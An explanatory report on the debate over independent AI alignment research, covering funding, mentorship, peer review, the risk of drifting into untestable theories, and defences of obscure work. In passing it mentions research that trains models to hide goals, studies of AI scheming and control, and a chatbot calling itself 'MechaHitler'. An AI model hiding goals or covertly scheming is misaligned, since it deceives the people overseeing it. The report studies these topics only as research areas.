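# The case against independent AI alignment research, and the replies to it

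## What independent alignment research is and why people do it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems more capable than the people in charge. Some of it is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a language model to hide a goal and then test which methods uncover it. Some of it is theoretical, such as attempts to define "agent" or "goal" mathematically. AI companies, nonprofits, universities and a few government institutes employ people to do this work. Other people, whom the field calls independent researchers, do it alone, usually on grants paid to them personally.

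People have argued for years about whether anyone should do alignment research independently, mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Donors from that movement fund much of alignment research, including work by independent researchers.

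### Three meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" conflates three things: having no employer, no supervisor, and no inherited research agenda. A supervisor here means someone more experienced who regularly looks at the work and can say that it is going wrong. Having no inherited agenda means the researcher chose the problem and the method instead of joining a line of work that somebody else had laid out.

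A researcher can be independent in one of these ways and not in another. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, offers an optional extension for fellows who want to finish a project. In the four-month extension that began in April 2024, 36 fellows kept access to their mentors and to a research manager. They had no employer and had to find their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant fund in the effective altruism movement, or from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving. A doctoral student can have a supervisor and an institution but pursue a personal agenda. One former fellow told MATS in 2024 about returning to a PhD at Imperial and trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis project. A self-employed researcher can spend a whole grant extending a method that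 a company's lab published, with no agenda of their own.

John Wentworth, a former data scientist who works on the theory of agency, drew a similar distinction in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a LessWrong post published no later than November 2021. He uses "independent" to mean mainly self-employed, but in practice also having no template to follow. Someone with a mentor may be formally self-employed without being independent in that broader sense.

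The employment sense of "independent" is the most useful one for defining who this report is about. An independent researcher does alignment research outside any employer or university, usually on a personal grant. The objections to working this way have different causes. Money is a problem because the researcher has no employer, and learning the craft is hard without a supervisor. The risk of drifting into a private theory comes mostly from setting one's own agenda. A fellow on the MATS extension, for example, is exposed to the money problem but fairly well protected from the other two.

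### From one grant to the next

The work runs in a cycle: an application, a funder's decision, the grant, some months of research, publication, and then another application.

Most of the effort of applying for a grant comes before filling out the application. Wentworth describes how people get alignment grants, using a rough model from Oliver Habryka, then an LTFF manager. A few write an application that by itself shows a grasp of the problem and a real strategy. Some have a reference from someone the managers trust. The rest have public writing that shows the same grasp and strategy, and Wentworth expected most newcomers to take that route. Funders are looking for legible work, meaning work whose quality an outsider can judge without long study.

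BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that now makes many of the grants to individuals, estimates that the application form for its larger personal grants takes 45 minutes. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, applicants supply samples of recent work, milestones, a simple budget and a "theory of change", which explains how their work would lower the risk of catastrophe. BlueDot interviews the promising applicants and decides in about two weeks. Successful applicants sign an agreement stating that they are not an employee, worker or contractor, and they handle their own tax. BlueDot asks for weekly progress updates and holds regular check-ins, which is more oversight than Wentworth described. Recipients who get a full-time job return any unspent money.

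Independent researchers usually publish on LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum, or the preprint server arXiv, none of which requires peer review. Of the former fellows MATS surveyed in 2024, 68 percent had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Researchers also use their publications as evidence in their next application, so a project that yields nothing presentable weakens that application too.

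### The case for doing it

Wentworth's post is the classic favourable account of independent alignment research. He wrote that he was 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and set his own research agenda. Each grant application took about a day to write, and he got a decision in about a month. He was glad to be rid of academic bureaucracy, and told postgraduates and adjunct professors with the right skills that they could probably earn more as independent researchers.

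Those figures come from one successful person in 2021 or shortly before, and the day per application leaves out the groundwork, which the post also describes. Wentworth left his job in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019, after trying several things. He guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted could do it in a few months.

His main argument, though, is about the field, and would stand even if the pay were worse. He argues that alignment is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers do not yet agree on its basic questions, methods or standards of success. Finding the right way to frame the problem is therefore a central part of the job. People who join an existing organisation tend to adopt its framing. If the existing framings are inadequate, as Wentworth thought, the field needs people who are not obliged to use them. He compares the situation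 to optics before Newton, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described it, when every writer had to build the subject again from its foundations. The drawback, which Wentworth accepts, is that independent researchers must spend a great deal of effort explaining to everyone else what they are doing and why.

The need for new framings is a weak reason to expect them from people without employers. A salaried senior scientist who is free to choose projects could produce them too, and a beginner with total freedom may produce nothing new. Wentworth acknowledges the second problem, quoting another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, who had noticed that people who set out in an untried direction mostly end up in the obvious one that everybody has tried. His remedy is to bring in knowledge that others in the field lack; his own came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos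 theory. He was also writing for people who already had roughly a graduate-level technical education, whereas much of the later criticism concerns people without one.

Some more recent evidence supports Wentworth's side. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on existing agendas. If employers hire for that, few of their employees will develop new agendas. But most of the technical organisations also expected people who originate research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work, so some of the people Wentworth had in mind may yet find jobs.

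### Funding for individuals in 2026

Most of the funding Wentworth described is gone. He called the LTFF the best grantmaker for this kind of work and said it had too few good projects to fund. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from an online grant platform, the LTFF gave away $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. Its public database shows $1.2 million in 20 grants for 2025. The fund closed in August 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager explained that other funders now support much of the same work and that the managers wanted to do other things. The post also lists grants to individuals among the kinds that had caused legal complications for the charity that houses the fund.

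The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals and expects most grants to be under $150,000. But in explaining the fund's purpose, EA Funds argued that the field is short of organisations and that early grants should help people found them. As of early November 2026, the fund had not published any grants of its own.

BlueDot now handles far more personal grants. By Manifund's count, it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year. Most were small, but 84 recipients shared $5.3 million in Career Transition Grants, which run from $20,000 to $200,000 and averaged about $63,000. In September 2026, BlueDot took over a similar programme, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which asked for a 250-word proposal and aimed to answer within six weeks. Individuals can also post a proposal publicly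 on Manifund or apply to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share one pool of applications.

Applicants can now get a grant faster if they pick the right funder. BlueDot takes an average of five days on grants of up to $20,000, while the Transformative AI Fund quotes six to eight weeks and warns of delays. But open rounds can be very competitive. A $1 million round that closed in July 2026, run by a new initiative called grantmaking.ai, drew 581 applications and funded 33. A fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Many of those proposals may have been poor, but applicants clearly can't assume they'll get money just by asking for it.

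The purpose of the funding has also changed. Wentworth presented independence as a way of life, funded one grant at a time. BlueDot's programme funds a defined period of transition, which may end in "a sustained independent contribution", but most of its terms suit someone on the way to a job.

### Choice and fallback

Some people work independently because they prefer it, and others because nobody hired them. Both reasons appear in answers former fellows gave MATS in 2024. One wrote, "I have about 10 project ideas that I'd like to independently pursue." Another had spent years applying for every AI safety position that fit their constraints, and had tried short-term grants meanwhile.

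The best evidence on how many people do independent research as a fallback comes from the 2024 MATS extension, and it is thin. Near the end of the programme, MATS asked fellows about their plans and got 16 replies. Almost all hoped to join an existing organisation, as their first or second choice. About five months after the programme, MATS heard from 18 fellows, six of whom were doing independent research. Several fellows described themselves as between things, or as working alone while they looked for a permanent post. Visas also played a part, since many of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area. The samples are too small, and only partly overlap, so they can't give a reliable percentage, but for this group independent research looks much more like a temporary arrangement than a preferred career.

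This has little to do with a lack of ability. The interviews of late 2025 traced the shortage of junior posts to a shortage of senior people who can supervise, so organisations hire only those who need hardly any supervision. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in an EA Forum comment that the fellowship accepted about 15 percent of applicants, and that many of those it rejected were proficient researchers or engineers whose other options, including independent research, were worse.

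The difference matters for every criticism that follows. If someone has a job offer, hearing that they would learn more under a good supervisor gives them a reason to take it. This may also be true of someone without an offer, but it may give them no reason to stop, because their alternatives are an unrelated job, more study, or research in the evenings. In their case, the criticism is more relevant to funders and to organisations that could create supervised places. Worries about private theories apply more to people who chose independence, often for the freedom to follow an unusual idea.

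Nobody knows how many people are in either group, because no census of the field counts independent researchers. The usual figure comes from a MATS survey of early to mid 2024, in which 29 percent of 72 respondents (about 21 people) said they were doing alignment research independently. Another 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, the study of how to keep untrusted AI systems in check. The respondents made up 46 percent of alumni from the first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. The true share of independent researchers among these alumni would be about 13 percent if none of those who did not respond were independent, but it could be well above 29 percent if unemployed and self-employed alumni were the least likely to respond.

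There is no confirmed newer figure. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but its published analysis (MATS, 2026) gives no share for independent research. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond, and its figures for employment at safety organisations are inconsistent, with 83 to 100 percent for every cohort in the table but "50–80%+" in the text. Such gaps are common. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, written by an evaluation specialist, checked 17 programmes and found that two published a response rate for the surveys behind their claims and none published a comparison group. A survey of MATS alumni also misses everyone who never got into a fellowship, the people who have the least help.

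Critics of independent research make four main charges. People who work alone have no experienced researcher to learn from, so they pick up the craft slowly or badly. The criticism they get is too rare, slow or inexpert to show them which of their work is wrong or unimportant. Some settle into a private theory that nobody can test and can no longer be corrected. And they live on short, uncertain grants without the protections of a job, which harms their finances, their health and eventually their research.

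## Working without mentors, colleagues or reviewers

Around the start of 2023, a researcher at FAR AI, a nonprofit AI safety lab, wrote a long LessWrong comment about why the field had so few senior researchers. One reason was that many juniors ended up working alone. The comment, combined with what other critics have written, gives an argument in four steps:

1. People learn research judgment mainly by working beside researchers who already have it.
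2. Independent researchers rarely get to do that.
3. Comments on forum posts and decisions by funders don't make up for it.
4. So most independent researchers do weaker work than they would in an organisation, and take longer to mature.

Research judgment covers decisions that textbooks can't settle, such as which question to spend six months on, whether a surprising result is a bug, and when to give up. The FAR AI researcher thought it needs supervision mainly because they knew of no other field where juniors work without any. They accepted that some people, such as Wentworth, do well alone, but doubted that most could, and especially that someone who never works with experienced researchers would become one.

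The FAR AI researcher also argued that two years of independent research look bad on a CV if they yield no good papers or code, whereas even a mediocre PhD ends in a title. Marius Hobbhahn agreed in *Some advice on independent research* (2022) that independent researchers have to create their own credentials. He was then a doctoral student who did independent research on the side, and now runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Solo work can also impress employers. Someone who reviews applications wrote on the EA Forum in early 2026 that high-quality single-author work is an especially strong signal. But that only helps people whose projects succeed, and the FAR AI researcher was worried about people whose projects fail.

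Hobbhahn also described a paradox. Institutions would often want to hire anyone who can construct a good research agenda, and anyone who can't will probably do poor research alone. This implies that hardly anybody should work independently. Hobbhahn didn't accept this conclusion, partly because institutions had, and still have, too few places for all the people they might want.

### What people miss when they work alone

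First-hand accounts mostly support the critics. An independent researcher in London, replying to the FAR AI comment, had spent nine months building skills and had come close to getting jobs at local organisations. They found that without feedback from more experienced people, ideas developed slowly and it was hard to know whether to persist with one or try another. Someone else in the thread, who had left mainstream machine learning for alignment, wanted colleagues to share the routine coding and a reviewer to point out mistakes.

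Beginners may also be unable to tell what is new. Jozdien, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, had tried to do something entirely original straight away, without knowing the field well enough to recognise originality or to see which parts would be hard. Jozdien became discouraged and procrastinated for a long time. In *So you want to contribute to AI governance research*, a February 2026 discussion, a researcher in that neighbouring field described dropping a project at the planning stage because someone else's paper had covered it. Without much mentorship, they found it hard to judge whether they had the right question or methods. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that a group at Google or OpenAI can make a small project obsolete within weeks. Its first piece of advice to the author's past self is to find a structured programme.

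Hobbhahn's post includes a composite story of how independent projects usually go. A newcomer gets a grant for an idea that sounds plausible to a funder with general knowledge of alignment. The first obstacles are bigger than expected, so the researcher cuts the project down, finds that it's still too ambitious, and narrows it to one small piece. When the grant runs out, the researcher publishes something unfinished, gets a few kind comments and moves on. A supervisor might have told the researcher in the first week that the plan was too big.

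People who work alone have found partial substitutes for colleagues. In 2023 an independent researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, posted a list of them under some career advice. The researcher recommended choosing a kind of research in which experiments give quick answers, using existing tools, and reading critics of one's own subfield. The researcher also held imaginary meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, wrote up the minutes, and sometimes had GPT-4 play the parts, but still suspected that people are more productive in groups. Today's models are much better critics than GPT-4, so having nobody to spot mistakes is probably less of a problem now.

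All these people chose to write about their experience, and those who were content working alone may have had less reason to. Still, several describe having no one who knew enough to tell them early that a project wasn't worth doing.

### Whether a young field needs apprentices

One commenter replied to the FAR AI researcher that Einstein had his miracle year, 1905, while working outside a university. More broadly, the commenter argued that pre-paradigmatic work is probably easier to do alone than work in a settled field. Most people who try will produce nothing useful, but that is common in academic research too, and a few who establish a new paradigm could justify the rest.

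Einstein is a weak example. By 1905 he had a physics education and was completing a doctorate, and he thanked his friend Michele Besso for discussions in the relativity paper. The broader point, that a mentor in an unsettled field has less to pass on, is stronger and close to Wentworth's. But knowing how to check a result or when to abandon a project is useful under any framing, and that is much of what the people quoted above were missing. Even on this reply, most independents will fail. It therefore gives funders, who can back many people and benefit from the rare success, a better reason to support independent research than it gives any one person to do it.

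Working beside others doesn't guarantee correction either. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes a field where researchers, funders and company staff often live, work and socialise together. Academics who study language processing complained that the many new trainees in interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. Many of these trainees come through mentored programmes. Another group of academics warned that most papers on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect powerful AI soon, and that this invites groupthink. A mentor from inside the field can catch a beginner's errors, but it may take an outsider to question an assumption that their whole circle shares.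 One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested finding a supervisor outside AI safety who has useful tools and is happy for the student to apply them to safety.

*Hitchhikers guide to research* (2025) advises against working completely independently without prior experience, because people with neither a mentor nor peers are more likely to get things wrong and become cranks. It suggests that beginners join open science communities, where they can contribute to other people's projects and meet collaborators. Limiting the warning to inexperienced people is sensible, because someone with ten years of research behind them has already had an apprenticeship, even if they now work independently.

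### Company without an employer

Independent researchers don't have to work alone. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call for proposals, offered individuals and teams a grant, typically $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing power and a desk in San Francisco or Berlin. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work from one of these hubs and only considers requests for money alone in exceptional cases, because it believes the value comes from what colleagues do together between scheduled events.

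This helps only some people. The 2026 call covered computing hardware that communities control, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science, so many ordinary alignment projects wouldn't fit. A hub also doesn't help people who can't move to it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, commented on Hobbhahn's post that he had worked independently because he didn't want to change cities and few organisations would hire remotely. Offices can also close. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, shut its shared office in Berkeley in 2023, after its staff came to doubt that growing the field was doing good.

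Working near other researchers is also different from being supervised. Fellows in the 2024 MATS extension had mentors, but usually met them less often than during the ten-week main programme. Fifty fellows applied for the 36 places, and acceptance required their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and a grant. Just under half of those accepted worked from LISA, a shared office in London, about a tenth from an office in Berkeley, and the rest remotely.

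Research managers at MATS partly made up for having less contact with mentors. Their role is something between a project manager and a coach. They meet fellows regularly, discuss priorities and technical ideas, track deadlines and help with the paper. Fellows benefited more from their managers during the extension than in the main programme. MATS thought this was largely because mentors had stepped back and fellows had to be more independent. One fellow said their manager had helped them get from "stupid/crackpot ideas" to solid results. Others needed very little help, and some of the most junior fellows weren't sure what a manager was for.

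About 75 percent of the fellows published something, whether a paper, a forum post or code. MATS reports that 57 percent published peer-reviewed papers, but it describes this in one place as a share of the whole cohort and in another as a share of those who published, which would be about 43 percent of the cohort. Fellows were evenly split between those who said their output fell short of their original goals, met them or exceeded them.

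The fellows' later careers were less encouraging. Of the 18 fellows MATS heard from five months later, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, three were unemployed, and one had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research. MATS's summary lists only one person at a technical safety organisation, although its main text puts about 17 percent, or three people, at "established orgs" of some kind. Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and did.

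Good support helped people finish projects, but it didn't create jobs for them or remove all the problems of working alone. Some fellows felt more isolated than in the main programme. In one case, new fellows extended an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. The survey at the end of the extension probably understates such problems, because most replies came from people at the London office, who had the most company.

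### Forum comments and peer review

A mentor helps during the work, while a peer reviewer, ideally an expert with no stake in it, judges the finished result. Working alone means going without a mentor, but limited peer review affects the whole field, and independent researchers can submit to the same conferences as anyone else.

The builders of the Alignment Forum chose a forum over a journal because they expected faster and more comprehensive review. Some work does get it. Transformer says that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions at a speed that traditional venues rarely match. But *An alignment journal*, a series of posts by people founding a peer-reviewed journal for the field, calls this feedback "extremely uneven". It says that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. A newcomer's first post is unlikely to be that popular, so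 it may not get such a review.

A doctoral student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the fullest case for formal review in an EA Forum post written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The student argued that when many people have tried hard to answer a practical question about how to organise something, a small group should trust their answer over its own reasoning. Since almost every academic discipline has settled on peer review, the student thought alignment researchers should use it too. The student didn't count forum comments as peer review, because commenters may not be experts and can't stop publication, and an author can leave a serious objection unanswered deep in a thread where nobody will read it. The student answered the worry that outside reviewers would dismiss alignment researchers' ideas by citing a paper that had passed review at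 a venue backed by a leading AI association, which argued that advanced AI would, under certain conditions, probably kill everyone.

The post included a complaint about the lack of feedback on forums. The student had proved a safety result about a certain kind of AI agent and published it at a top conference on AI theory, but the accompanying forum post drew only 22 upvotes and one comment. A reader replied that enough qualified people had probably seen the paper, and that its assumptions made it less important than the student believed. The student disputed the reader's account of those assumptions. Whoever was right, the student had been unable to tell whether experts had ignored the paper or had read it and been unimpressed. Researchers whose work is less prominent have this problem more often.

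There are good replies to the case for peer review. Peer review is slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". The reviews are also often poor. Reviewing is unpaid and hard, and enough overworked academics have passed the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice. The argument that peer review is the convention is weaker than it looks, since machine learning researchers now mostly read and discuss papers as preprints, before any review. Reviewers can also reward the wrong things. The reader who criticised the student's paper thought that theorists who write for peer review tend to make assumptions that keep the mathematics tractable but make the results less relevant.

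The student's best answer is that somebody has to do the work of checking. Slow, imperfect review is a reason to look for a better system, but it doesn't show that a forum is better. The new journal is an attempt to build a better system. *An alignment journal* promises rapid review by paid reviewers whose work is credited, along with some automation. If the journal works, independent researchers may gain more from it than company researchers, because they have fewer other ways to get an expert to read a paper closely.

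For now, review at least gives outsiders a clear verdict on their work. In *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, an independent researcher describes getting a paper on AI security, written with another independent researcher, into a workshop at a 2026 conference. The work took about eight months, and the author says roughly half of that went to writing and strategic mistakes. The author considers acceptance a reasonable bar for calling oneself a productive researcher, but it came too late to save any of that time.

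Funders' decisions are even less informative. A funder judges a plan before the research is done, and a rejection may only mean that the money ran out. Foresight takes about three months to review proposals and gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. BlueDot's weekly updates and check-ins are better and closer to supervision, but they are only for people who have already won a grant.

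People inside organisations often lack independent review as well. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers before release, mostly to judge how they would look. Employees avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. They usually have colleagues who can find errors in a draft, which is a real advantage over working alone, but it doesn't mean that outside experts have checked the organisation's work.

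### Whether employed researchers do better work

In a LessWrong thread about whether donors should fund people or organisations, one participant cited a common belief in the field that most people do worse research when independent. Another replied that much of the best work came from independents and very small organisations. This commenter granted that many independents make no progress and that organisations get more reliable output from their staff. But they thought a large part of that output was harmful, because people who lose their way on a hard alignment problem inside a lab drift into machine learning engineering, and often into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. They added that academics get pulled towards prestige.

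This disagreement is partly about how to judge research output. People who want a dependable flow of competent papers will favour organisations, while those who think a few unusual ideas matter most, and that much of that flow speeds up dangerous technology, may accept a high failure rate among independents. *A rocket interpretability analogy* similarly argues that companies have obvious reasons to steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that also improves their products.

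The commenter's examples fit small teams better than solitary researchers. They named Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, describing them as teams of three or four. Members of such a team have colleagues, and the Alignment Research Center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. A team like that avoids a large company's incentives and still has the experienced colleagues that the FAR AI researcher wanted for juniors.

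Counting papers wouldn't show whether working alone harms research, because employers pick the applicants who already look strongest. Their staff would probably publish better work than independent researchers even if working alone did no harm. Employees also have more computing power and more help, so mentorship may explain little of the difference. Lists of great independent research are biased the other way, because they include Wentworth but leave out everyone who spent a year on a grant, got nowhere and took another job.

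The MATS extension doesn't separate these effects either. Its fellows had passed a competitive admission process and then won approval from a mentor, a funder and the people who assessed their research plans, so they might have published a lot anywhere. They also kept some access to mentors throughout, so their results are weak evidence about people who have none. MATS had no similar group without support to compare them with.

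A programme with more good applicants than places could run a fairer test. It could give all its borderline candidates the same funding and choose half of them by lot to receive supervision. A few years later, experts could judge everyone's work without knowing who had been supervised. The results would show how supervision affects promising beginners, but would be much less informative about experienced scientists who want to be left alone to pursue an unusual idea.

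## Drifting into theories that nobody can test

An experienced scientist with an unusual idea may not need a supervisor, but still needs some way to find out if the idea is wrong. Critics worry that people who choose their own problems and work alone can lose that check. They call this crank risk, the risk that a researcher settles into a private theory that neither evidence nor other people can correct.

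Nothing that could happen in the next year would make a crank give up their theory, so asking what would change a researcher's mind is more useful than asking how strange the theory looks. Most new ideas in science turn out to be wrong, and a researcher who discovers that theirs is wrong and moves on is not a crank. Neither is someone who rejects the whole field's approach but can say what would change their mind. Work that is hard to evaluate, such as a long proof in an obscure branch of mathematics, is easier to mistake for crank work. Nearly all readers may be unable to follow the proof, but if one competent reader finds a gap, the author has to repair it or withdraw the theorem.

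### How the drift happens

The drift can begin sensibly, when a researcher who thinks the existing approaches are inadequate picks a problem that nobody else is working on. The usual terms don't quite fit, so the researcher coins new ones. Critics then have to learn the new terms before they can object, and few will do that for an unknown author. The posts get little response, and the researcher can assume that readers didn't understand them, when readers may have seen nothing in them. Meanwhile the theory grows to cover more and more, until its author can no longer name a result that would count against it.

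People who do good original work go through most of these steps too, and they can do so despite odd vocabulary and years of silence as long as they know what failure would look like. The damage comes at the last step, when a researcher loses that knowledge. Nobody seems to have counted how many independent researchers get that far.

The comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 LessWrong post by the researcher Wei Dai, include a mild case of private vocabulary. One participant kept returning to their own concept, the "outcome influencing system", which covered both AI systems and human institutions. They found it hard to explain their views without the term, and admitted they were uncomfortable with how stuck they had become on promoting it. Another commenter advised them to treat the concept as a hypothesis that might or might not prove useful, and to show people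 the benefits before the terminology. The participant took this well and was clearly not a crank, but the exchange required a stranger patient enough to engage with the idea.

### The complaint about forum culture

Some critics think LessWrong itself encourages the drift. *Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research*, written by someone who had recently started an alignment programme, is an angry response to the advice they had absorbed beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had written of working out the dangers of AI from "the null string", meaning from no input. Other popular posts said to start with the hardest part of the problem, or warned that the usual cycle of building, testing and fixing would fail for very powerful AI. Others mocked researchers for choosing projects that were sure to yield a paper.

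The writer took all this as an instruction to sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence. Each slogan discouraged something that ordinary researchers rely on: reading earlier work, choosing a project small enough to finish, running experiments, or solving an easier version first. The writer ended up doing either nothing or work only loosely related to the problem. They changed their mind after seeing that alignment researchers mostly improved on other people's results and tested what they could.

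This is one person's account. Its author says it describes the effect of the advice, not what anyone intended, and agrees with many of the points behind the slogans. One commenter replied that people can both reason for themselves and read everything relevant, and that when experiments are impossible, switching to a problem that allows them won't solve the original one. That reply is fair, but it addresses what the slogans were meant to say, and someone working alone may have nobody to point out that they have taken a slogan too literally.

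An organiser of ILIAD, a conference for alignment theory, made a related complaint in late 2024. Wentworth had just published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post that dismissed most alignment research and praised the conference as an exception. The organiser thought mathematical theory was neglected and possibly crucial, but saw growing contempt for mainstream work in parts of the LessWrong community. They suspected this was because the field had become respectable and the community had lost influence over it. The organiser quoted another theorist, who said that people who reject the mainstream approach should demonstrate a better one in an experiment or a model, mainly to check their own thinking.

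A critic on the contemptuous side asked what a researcher should do, other than keep repeating the point, if newcomers go on ignoring flaws that the researcher believes will make their alignment methods fail. In this hypothetical, some colleagues agree about the flaws, and the researcher has already explained them to tens or hundreds of newcomers. In the same discussion, though, the critic inferred that most of the field didn't understand the flaws, partly from the research people chose to do. Someone who had understood the objection and rejected it would make the same choice, so a critic who always treats disagreement as a failure to understand can't be persuaded by any informed opponent.

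### Groups can lose the means of correction too

When nobody can tell whether alignment research is any good, people may start judging it by whether prominent researchers like it. Newcomers then become prominent by producing work those researchers like and holding the right opinions, and go on to judge the next newcomers. One critic on LessWrong suspected that words such as "pre-paradigmatic" protect theorists from having to show results, and found it suspicious that so many of the field's classic ideas predict nothing testable until AI "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capabilities, has begun.

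This drift is a failure of groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered alignment theory, gave its researchers colleagues and salaries. A theorist it had once supported credited it with solid contributions but also described it as something of an echo chamber that engaged too little with earlier research. An independent researcher may find it easier to defy a group's consensus, having no boss who shares it, but will probably still need the group's members for references and grants. One suggested remedy is a contest in which judges compare two proposals point by point without knowing who wrote them.

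### The defence of obscure work

Wentworth's post makes the opposite accusation. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. In his main example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on how to make an AI system report what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors that humans rely on. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether they will help humanity survive. Wentworth argues that as this happens across the field, most people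 end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Newcomers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to start, flinch, and then find a reason to do something easier. He thinks people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc are less likely to flinch because they can see where to begin.

The story of Alice and Bob is the stronger half of the argument. It assumes only that funders and researchers respond to visible progress, and Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. The flinching model is harder to test. He says that anyone you argue out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, so he can explain away every defence of mainstream work. He links to posts that argue the technical case but declines to argue it in this one.

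A later LessWrong reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another objected that the known difficulties with debate don't rule it out, and that people often give up on testing and fixing at the first obstacle. Work that looks shallow can also turn out to matter enormously, as scaling language models did. For years many academics looked down on simply making the models bigger, and an important early paper on how performance improves with scale drew little attention.

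Even if Wentworth is right, his argument does little to support working alone. Alice and Bob may both be funded by grants, so independence doesn't protect them from funders who want visible results. He recommends that people working on the core problems have their own community, mostly separate from the current field.

A more personal version of the defence comes from tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), written after about a decade of trying. The post argues that the most important problems tend to be illegible, so people who work on them should expect less money, mentorship and collaboration. It advises them to study what others have learned but defer as little as possible, because nobody has yet stated the problems properly.

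Taken alone, that could lead to crankery. But tsvibt also demands relentless self-criticism. Researchers should invent complete proposals for safe AI and work out the fundamental reason each one fails, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. They should also notice when they are hoping an idea is good because it would bring them recognition. Someone who has abandoned five proposals for stated reasons has evidence that they can correct their mistakes. However, the same person proposes each idea and tries to break it, so they may miss the same flaw both times.

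### Whether obscurity or testing says much about value

Wei Dai gives the best argument that illegible problems matter more. He uses "illegible" for problems that company leaders and policymakers can't readily understand, which is a little different from work that funders can't judge. He argues that leaders probably won't release an AI system while problems they understand remain unsolved. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Researchers and funders also tend to overlook illegible problems, so an extra person may achieve more by working on them.

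One commenter doubted that leaders would wait, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The commenter also suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and asked for examples. Wei Dai responded with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list that includes the possibilities that AI will concentrate power and that attackers will have a lasting advantage over defenders. Some of the problems he listed have since become easier for others to understand, which shows that obscure concerns can be real. But nobody kept a matching list of obscure concerns that came to nothing, so his list can't show how often such concerns turn out to be real.

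Even if important projects are more likely than others to look obscure, an obscure project can still be very unlikely to be important. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 5,000 projects are important, and that 80 percent of the important ones look obscure to outsiders, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Then 80 projects would be both obscure and important, and 1,960 would be obscure and unimportant. An obscure project would have about a 4 percent chance of being important, compared with 2 percent for projects overall. This fits Wei Dai's own conclusion that the most valuable thing to do with an obscure problem is usually to make it clear to other people.

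The critics' premise that untested theory is probably worthless also needs qualifying. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older EA Forum post, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably progress the same way. This is a good reason to expect most theories to fail. But mathematicians have often developed ideas long before anyone had a use for them, and tsvibt sees most work on the mathematics of agency as similar, healthy and eventually useful but very slow.

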